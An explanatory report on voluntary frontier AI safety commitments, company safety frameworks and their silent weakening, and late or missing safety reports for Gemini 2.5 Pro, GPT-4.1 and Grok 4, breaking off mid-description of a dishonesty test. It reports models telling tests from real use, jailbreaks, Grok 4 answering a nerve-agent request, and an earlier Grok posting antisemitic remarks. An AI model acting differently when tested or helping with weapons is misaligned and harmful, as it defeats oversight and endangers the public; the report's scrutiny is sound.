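# Voluntary safety frameworks among frontier AI developers, and what happens when one does not follow them

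## What AI developers have promised to test and publish

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Since 2023, many of them have promised to test their models for severe dangers, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and to publish what they find. They have also promised to write down in advance what they will do if a model proves dangerous. These commitments are called voluntary because no law required them when the companies made them. Two sets of commitments cover companies across the industry. The White House first obtained one from seven companies in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced the other at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

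Companies that keep these promises do so by publishing two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy for all of a company's future models. It sets out which dangers the company tests for, what results would require action, and what action the company would take. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports how the company tested one particular model, what risks it found, and which safeguards it added.

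### One model, from first test to published report

A hypothetical company has almost finished training a new model, Heron. Long before Heron existed, the company identified ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. The most common worries in the frameworks that METR, a research non-profit, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. For each worry, the company set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

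A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic technical background, and so enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The most important word is "counterfactual". OpenAI compares the model's help with what a person could do using the tools available in 2021. A model that recites a textbook does not meet the threshold, because the novice could have read the textbook. Suppose Heron's developer has adopted the same threshold.

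The company next runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with severe harm or could itself escape control. Biologists write long questions about laboratory work and compare Heron's answers with those of experts. The company may also run an uplift trial, in which some novices plan a task with Heron's help and others plan it without. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps. METR notes that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also scored it on a public set of biology questions.

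A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. If Heron refuses every question, the testers have learned nothing about what it could do for a person who finds a way around the refusals. So they try to draw out its full ability, a step they call elicitation. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

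The results may well be unclear. The experts might find Heron's advice mostly sound, and the novices who used it might do somewhat better, but in a small trial. Several real developers were in roughly this position in 2025. They announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Heron's developer does the same. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying rule an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model shows a specified ability, the company takes a specified step.

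Some safeguards govern how people use Heron. The company can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter dangerous questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, or restrict access to customers it has vetted. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because a thief who copies the weights can run Heron without any filter. The company then assesses the remaining risk.

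Developers' frameworks also set conditions for releasing a model. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, Meta does not release a model at high risk and stops developing it at critical risk. Both companies make these decisions internally. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, but the company's leaders can overrule it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers recommend that OpenAI remove this power.

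The last step is the system card, and outsiders depend on it more than on any other step. They can learn from the framework what the company said it would do with a model like Heron, but they need the card to learn whether it ran the tests, how near Heron came to the threshold, and which safeguards it put in place. If Heron goes on sale without a card, nobody outside the company can tell whether it followed the framework. If the card appears two months later, customers will have gone two months without that information.

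Heron's developer is more thorough than some real developers. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. All of them included some deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Their contents also vary a good deal. xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, which makes the thresholds easy to check, but the benchmarks may not measure the danger. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, writes mostly about harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and less about catastrophe.

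### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (Ayyub and Shakil, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, 2024). xAI did not join in any of these rounds.

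The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Several have little to do with severe danger, such as those on watermarks for AI-generated pictures, research on bias, and AI for cancer detection and the climate. The companies promised that both outsiders and their own staff would red-team models, or deliberately try to make them misbehave, in areas that include biological and cyber risk. They also promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the model's limitations, its effects on society, the results of adversarial testing, and the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as the company can responsibly disclose them.

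That wording quite clearly commits a company to publishing a report, but it sets no deadline, so a company that publishes weeks after a release can still say it kept its promise. The signatories also did not promise to set thresholds or to hold back a model that does badly.

How much the companies have promised also depends on which models are "within scope". The commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every serious model released since then is within scope. If it means the day of release, a company has to publish a report only when its model is more powerful than everything already on the market, so a model that only matches a rival's is exempt. The list of 2023 models suggests the fixed date, but "frontier" ordinarily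 means whatever is most advanced at the time, and the text doesn't name anyone to decide which reading applies.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not tie the commitments to the Biden presidency.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months after the first White House announcement, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The group was far more international than the White House's and included Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from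 the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral from France.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the companies each promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available as an archived copy from AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigates them. Each company must also explain how it chose the thresholds, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

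In the strongest promise in either text, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can "keep risks below the thresholds". However, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government and other "trusted actors", and judges whether its own mitigations suffice. A company that sets its thresholds very high could keep this promise without ever stopping development or deployment.

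The signatories promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the ...". Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. The Seoul commitments cover more models than the White House text does on its narrow reading, because the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes models that only match, rather than exceed, "the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

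xAI signed the Seoul commitments and not the White House ones, so it matters whether anyone at Seoul promised system cards. They did, after a fashion. The signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, and one item is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses, which is the heading of the White House promise nearly word for word. But the Seoul companies did not repeat the sentence that extends the duty to every significant release and lists what a report should contain. Someone who accuses xAI of breaking its word over a missing system card therefore has a case, though a weaker one than the same person would have against Google or OpenAI, which signed both.

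### Who signed, and who has published

Sixteen organisations originally joined the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK Government's page for the commitments. METR counts four newcomers. Comparing the original sixteen with the names in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running index, shows that the four were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

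The newest count, in Louis Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), found twelve developers with a published framework as of September 2026, the same number METR counted in December 2025. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve. The table sorts the companies by what they signed and what they published.

| Companies | White House | Seoul | Published a safety framework |
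|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42, Magic, Naver, xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM, Inflection AI | Yes | Yes | No (IBM summarised its existing practices) |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | Yes | No (Samsung published one for on-device AI only) |
| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Yes | No | No, and never promised one |

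Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published the framework they promised. The eight that have not are mostly not developers of the most capable models, so the gap matters less to readers concerned mainly with those models. But the eight include Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which the Future of Life Institute graded among nine leading AI companies in July 2026. It recorded no published framework for either. Two significant Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not in the table because they signed neither set of commitments.

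### Five ways of not keeping to a convention

Non-adherence covers any failure to follow a safety convention, and it takes in some very different conduct.

Meta declined to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. It therefore had no obligations under the code, so a critic has to argue that good conduct required Meta to sign. Meta can answer that argument openly by saying what it thinks is wrong with the code.

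Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a particular document by a set date, and did not. It owed the document to the public and to the two governments that announced the promise. This is the simplest form of non-adherence to establish, because anyone can look for the document. Signing also brought Mistral some credit that a company that refused to sign did not get. When The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the Seoul promises, its announcement quoted Jimmy Pham's warning against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep.

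Companies can also publish their frameworks late. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and, by Zhu's dating, a finished version only in August. An earlier copy of METR's index still lists xAI's document as a draft. Whether xAI missed the deadline depends on whether a draft counts. Lateness matters even if the company eventually publishes, because a framework is a promise about how to treat the next model, and a late one does not cover any model released in the meantime.

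Samsung read its Seoul commitment narrowly and published a safety framework that covers only AI running on its devices. The dispute is over what the company had committed to do. Samsung could argue that the Seoul text concerns only models that match the most advanced ones, and that a company that trains no such model doesn't need a framework. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with Samsung's decision to sign. The words "significant" and "within scope" in the White House commitments leave similar room for interpretation, which a signatory could use to justify not publishing a system card.

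Finally, a company can rewrite its promise. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research relative to the pace in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling of that pace as an example. In a later version, it removed the dates and the example and referred only to "historical rates", while its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu found the change by comparing the two versions.

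Rewritten frameworks are harder to judge, because the Seoul signatories expressly reserved the right to change them. They wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they will then "provide transparency on this, including their reasons". This is sensible in a young field, where a threshold that looked right in 2023 may look wrong by 2026. Anthropic had the first framework, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023. Revising a framework therefore doesn't in itself break a commitment, but the company should explain the change candidly. If it weakens a promise without saying so, it has failed its readers even when the new text is defensible.

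To measure how candid these accounts are, Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked each material change against what the company had published about the revision. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Among companies that published some account of their revisions, readers could not identify 64% of the material changes from it. The figure was 30% if naming the general class of change counted as disclosure. Companies left weakenings unmentioned more often than strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul.

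The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. Language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. When he had two other models recode a sample, their coding closely matched his on the direction of changes, but much less on whether a company had announced them. The finding that changes to existing commitments mostly weaken them is therefore more reliable than the finding about whether companies announced the changes.

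### What "voluntary" leaves open

Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out that the first White House commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Seoul signatories went slightly further by agreeing to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether a company follows its own framework, though a company could meet that commitment by saying that no outsiders are involved.

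So far, the non-profits, academics, journalists and, as later cases show, employees of rival companies who judge compliance have done so on their own initiative. They work from what the companies choose to publish. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. Some of the evidence is self-reported. For example, the Future of Life Institute relies on Anthropic's answer to a survey when it records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can release a model on its preferred schedule and still claim to meet commitments much like its competitors'.

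Neither text provides a penalty for a breach, a procedure for complaints or a way to remove a signatory. Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* described the White House agreement as "not enforceable". A company that breaks its commitments therefore faces only embarrassment and whatever customers, staff and governments choose to do about it. Legislators have since begun to attach legal duties to the frameworks, in California from January 2026. Some of the people who welcomed the Seoul promises had wanted regulation from the start. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the UK Government's announcement that the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said in the same announcement that they would help lay the foundation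 for "concrete domestic regulation".

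## Google and OpenAI release models with late or missing safety reports

In spring 2025, two companies that had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments released models without a system card. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, three weeks after the public could use it. Google explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and announced that it would not publish a card, saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

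### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to TIME, and advertised that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer pointed out in *Google breaks its promises* that the announcement did not mention safety. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the report a week later, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) published that reply in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

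On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published the model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and would publish the card at the production launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests. But TIME noted that Google had opened the model to all of its free users only days earlier. That meant hundreds of millions of people, which is hard to reconcile with a limited release.

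Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety tests, and an AI governance expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

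In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) of 16 April, Google deferred the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available and promised further reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The document of 28 April was presumably the one coming soon. In the opening statement of the card's 9 May update, Google still mentioned the technical report but no longer promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

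On 29 August, the activist group PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan reported that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with dates. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul.

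xAI was also a candidate for such a letter, since it had by then published no safety report for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had picked Google because of its proximity, as DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Google did not answer when reporters asked whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It later told TIME that it had, and that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model. But the institute received the model only after 25 March, so it could not have warned anyone before the public had access.

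### When a preview counts as a release

The White House promise to report on significant "public releases" has no exception for experiments, and a model that anyone with a free account can use is a public release in the ordinary sense. Even if the promise covers only models more powerful than any already on the market, Google could not easily argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was out of scope, because it advertised the model as one of these.

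Google could have defended itself better than Doshi did by pointing out that the White House text sets no deadline and that Google did publish. The code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023 sets no deadline either. In the wording that Nolan and Kahn quote, Google agreed to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses. Transformer's verdict that Google broke its promises to the US government is therefore too strong if it refers to the literal text. It is fair as a judgement of what people reasonably took the promise to mean, because with no time limit a company could publish years later and still comply.

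The 16 April model card has only a brief section on safety, which hardly provides the test results that the White House commitment calls for, so 28 April is a better date for when Google met that commitment.

The "experimental" label has some justification. A company that shares a model with a few hundred vetted testers has not released it to the public, and the testers' findings may belong in the model card. But the danger, such as a model helping someone carry out an attack, depends on who can use the model and what it can do, and the label changes neither. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a car manufacturer that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

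Some delay may be reasonable, because safety staff might rush the tests or cut the write-up short if every card had to appear on the first day. But a company that wants a month can say so in advance, and Google had set no such period. Google's delay is also harder to excuse because Doshi said the tests were already complete, so the company had results it could have published.

A company can also retire a model while it is still labeled experimental. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". If that justifies the missing card, a company can offer a model to the public for its whole commercial life without having to publish a safety report. In early 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" but still published its safety findings.

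Google departed most clearly from the Seoul text by not explaining until August what role outsiders play, as it had promised to do, though a single sentence would have been enough. The institute's late access is less clearly a breach, because the companies promised to assess risks before deployment but only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025 for developers to build into their own software. Some developers had already been using GPT-4.1. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that it had been on the model-sharing service OpenRouter for two weeks under the code name Quasar.

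The next day, 15 April, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo as saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would therefore have no separate system card. OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) the same day. In it, the company promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release" and listed the releases for which it had already done so: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

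The two statements are technically consistent, since a promise about frontier models does not cover other models, but OpenAI's examples of frontier releases make the distinction questionable. In *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, OpenAI told developers that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" compared with GPT-4.5, at much lower cost, and that it would therefore switch GPT-4.5 off for them on 14 July. One day after announcing this replacement, OpenAI listed GPT-4.5 as a frontier release.

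The list also shows that OpenAI used the word "with" loosely. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025, and TIME found that its safety report followed 22 days later. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also came 22 days after the model's release.

According to Nolan, OpenAI's fuller argument is that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperform GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had not yet released o3 or o4-mini on 14 April, but its launch post for GPT-4.1 compares the model with two earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini.

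| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |

OpenAI's argument holds for mathematics and science, where GPT-4.1 was well behind the reasoning models, but not for software, where it beat every other OpenAI model in the comparison. Of the skills in the table, software is also the most directly relevant to cyberattacks, one of the dangers OpenAI tracks under its framework.

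### Who decides what is frontier

In practice, the company does, and OpenAI did not define the word in its post of 15 April.

Whether the White House commitments cover GPT-4.1 depends on whether "frontier" means the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier when a model is released. GPT-4.1 is clearly beyond the July 2023 frontier, so OpenAI owed a report under the first reading. It owed none under the second, because GPT-4.1 was not the most powerful model on sale. The Seoul definition is less favorable to OpenAI because a model only has to match the most advanced ones. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as "a leading model for coding" and claimed a state-of-the-art result on a test of understanding long videos, which makes it hard to argue that the model was not advanced enough to need a report.

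Miranda Bogen directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), she criticised OpenAI's framework for focusing on "frontier" models when companies had used technical definitions of that term as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

OpenAI's position has some merit, because companies release many variants of their models and running a full set of expert tests on each would take a great deal of work. If a stronger model has already stayed below the danger thresholds, a weaker one probably will too. But that is a prediction about test results, and the coding scores show how a model that is weaker overall can be stronger in one dangerous area. A company could publish its reasoning on a single page, naming the stronger model it relies on and the tests it repeated, so that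 outsiders could at least challenge it.

If a model is nearly as capable as an expensive one at a fraction of the price, a malicious user can also make many more attempts for the same money. A rule that exempts every model below the top score does not account for this.

Such an exemption could miss serious risks, as OpenAI's latest release shows. On 17 November 2026, the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as OpenAI's "new frontier model" and Sol as its model for everyday work. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra and nearly matches it on one coding benchmark, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. By the reasoning of April 2025, Sol might have needed no system card. OpenAI tested it anyway and rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, according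 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol rated lower than Astra on AI self-improvement, and customers could not have guessed either of Sol's ratings from its description as the everyday model.

### What Google and OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI soon began reporting on weaker models as well as its strongest. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the updated framework, covered the smaller o4-mini as well as o3 and placed both below the "High" threshold in every tracked category. In 2026 OpenAI published a card for the GPT-5.6 family while the models were still in preview. It covered the flagship and two lower-cost models, and OpenAI treated all three as "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk.

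OpenAI has also published system cards promptly for its newest models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, which Franzen (2026) gives as the launch date in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI explained in *GPT-6 Astra* that only a limited set of organisations had access at that point and that wider release would follow over the coming days. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also came out on launch day and covers both Astra and Sol. For some models in between, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to an earlier card.

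Google's reports have also become fuller. Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) that it was including more essential information than in previous cards. It announced its next major model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and released it to everyone on 13 October, the same date as the model card on Google's list. The separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on independent outside testing for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack risks, although Google had said little about outside testing in 2025.

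The record for Google's newest model is less clear. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* on 18 November, and five days later Google's list of model cards had no entry for it. The list may lag behind releases, so the missing entry does not prove that Neon came without a card. Google could not easily claim that Neon is too weak to need one, since it advertises the model as "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost.

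California's legal duties took effect before most of these reports appeared, so this improvement cannot all be credited to the voluntary promises.

### Why page counts are a poor measure

In July 2026 researchers found that companies' recent reports ranged in length from hundreds of pages to none. Later reports have also been long. The GPT-6 Astra card has more than 71 pages, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has at least 92. By contrast, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages by Nolan's count and eight by TIME's.

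A count of zero means that outsiders have nothing to check, but differences between long reports are much harder to interpret. In the Astra card, the chapter on the dangers covered by OpenAI's framework begins on page 71. The earlier pages cover topics such as health advice, false statements and users under 18, and more than 25 of them examine how well overseers can monitor the model. That material may be worth publishing, but it does not include the main tests of whether Astra could help with a biological weapon.

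Companies also differ in what they choose to assess. Google's report on Argon has about eleven pages on whether the model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation of people, and about two on whether it reaches the threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so it does not need a matching chapter, and Google's report could be longer for that reason alone. Page counts also depend on how companies divide their documents. Counting only Google's model card for Argon would miss the separate safety report, while OpenAI covers two models in one card and others in addenda.

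Some of the length comes from routine items. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who read the card closely in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, observed that many items have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look as expected, and he tried to skip them. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, since it opened its GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know.

A useful safety report includes the results that bear on each threshold, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and which outsiders tested the model and when. Google's 17-page document of April 2025 did well on specific results, but it did not name its "third-party external testers" or disclose that the UK institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

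## xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, on 9 July 2025 and did not publish a system card until six weeks later. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether one existed or would be published. Google had at least told reporters that a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was coming.

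### From the Seoul promise to the launch

xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but had only a draft framework ready by the deadline of February 2025. In xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 10 February, the company said it planned to release an updated version "within three months". A second copy of the draft, dated 20 February, contains the same promise. The finished version came on 20 August, so xAI was three months late even if the clock started with the second copy.

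The draft left most decisions open. xAI named the benchmarks it might use but wrote each limit as "X%", with an example number in brackets. It also expected the draft to apply only to models "not currently in development". That probably excluded Grok 4, whose training began in about September 2024, five months before the draft, according to a data disclosure attached to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025). xAI can therefore argue that it broke no rule of its own in July. But in that case, no framework covered its best model at launch, more than a year after xAI promised one at Seoul.

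Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream on a Wednesday night, and xAI claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please". According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4*, nobody mentioned the episode during the hour-long launch. xAI later apologised for the posts and also corrected Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions.

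Critics soon accused xAI of not testing Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, of testing it but withholding the results, and of giving it weak safeguards. They often made these accusations without distinguishing between them. Each needs its own evidence, because a company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results, or report fully on a model that has poor safeguards.

### Whether xAI tested the model

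Some commentators took xAI's silence to mean that it had run no tests. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser who directs the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, denied this on X, writing that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4. Nolan noted that Hendrycks gave no details of the results.

Hendrycks has a conflict of interest because he was defending a company he advises, but there is reason to believe him. He co-wrote two of the tests named in xAI's February draft, so the company had both the tests and an adviser who knew how to run them. On 20 August, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gave results for those two tests and several others. The accusation that xAI did no testing is very probably wrong.

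The timing of the tests is less clear. In the card, xAI reports on the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers" but does not date its tests, so some or all may have come after the launch. A month later, xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had evaluated that model "prior to release", but it made no such statement about Grok 4.

The evidence of outside testing is also thin. xAI cites "third-party testing" for its conclusion that Grok 4 is worse at hacking than a human professional, but doesn't name the tester. The first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute, according to AI Lab Watch, a watchdog blog run by Zach Stein-Perlman. xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change or updating the card's date.

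### What xAI held back for six weeks

xAI kept its results from the public for 42 days, and Hendrycks's reply concedes as much. xAI could defend the delay as Google might have defended its own, by pointing out that the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model. But the results make the delay look worse than Google's, which had concluded that its model was not yet dangerous.

In the card, xAI calls Grok 4's biology "the area of highest concern". BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The developer version of Grok 4 found it 47% of the time, compared with 38% for human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists average 22% on it, while the developer version of Grok 4 scored 60% and the consumer version 71%. The comparison is rough because xAI used only the text questions from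 a test that also includes images, but the gap is wide. xAI responded to it by adding filters against biological-weapons content to all its products.

These are the test results a government or a large customer would most want to see before a launch, although a high score does not prove that a model can help a novice build a weapon. xAI points out that the tests measure knowledge, not risk. Either xAI had the results on 9 July and withheld its most important safety finding, or it put the model on sale before it knew how capable the model was in the field that worried the company most.

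### How strong the safeguards were

xAI looks worst on the safeguards Grok 4 had in July. The company admits in its model card that earlier versions of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It credits much of the improvement to instructions in the system prompt, the text a company places ahead of every conversation. With those instructions, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's own collection, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark in which the model can carry out harmful tasks with software tools, the figure was 14%.

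Outsiders got worse results. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch, and in the days after xAI published the card, it still complied with a plain request for instructions for making a nerve agent. It stopped doing so soon afterwards. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, ran its own evaluations. Its product page, *Grok 4*, warns customers that the model was "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated for direct sale on Azure, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

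The choice of test questions may explain part of this disagreement. xAI tested Grok 4 on requests that showed clear criminal intent, and a model can learn to refuse those while still answering dangerous questions that state no motive. The card also describes Grok 4 as of late August and contains no separate measurements of the safeguards in place in July.

The antisemitic posts are weaker evidence on this point, because they came from an earlier version, and a chatbot's praise for Hitler does not mean it is any better at helping with a weapon. They are better evidence of how xAI controlled its models. xAI blamed the posts on its prompts, and Willison relayed the programmer Ian Bicking's remark that changing the prompt cannot make other companies' models racist. Six weeks later, xAI was relying on the system prompt as a main safeguard for Grok 4.

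### The August framework and its test for misalignment

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) contains two numerical rules for releasing a model. To limit misuse, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry. xAI developed these queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and keeps them private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The Grok 4 card reports no result under that name.

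The other rule covers loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. A model is acceptable if its dishonesty rate is "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. The card describes a set of 1,000 questions and a procedure with three steps:

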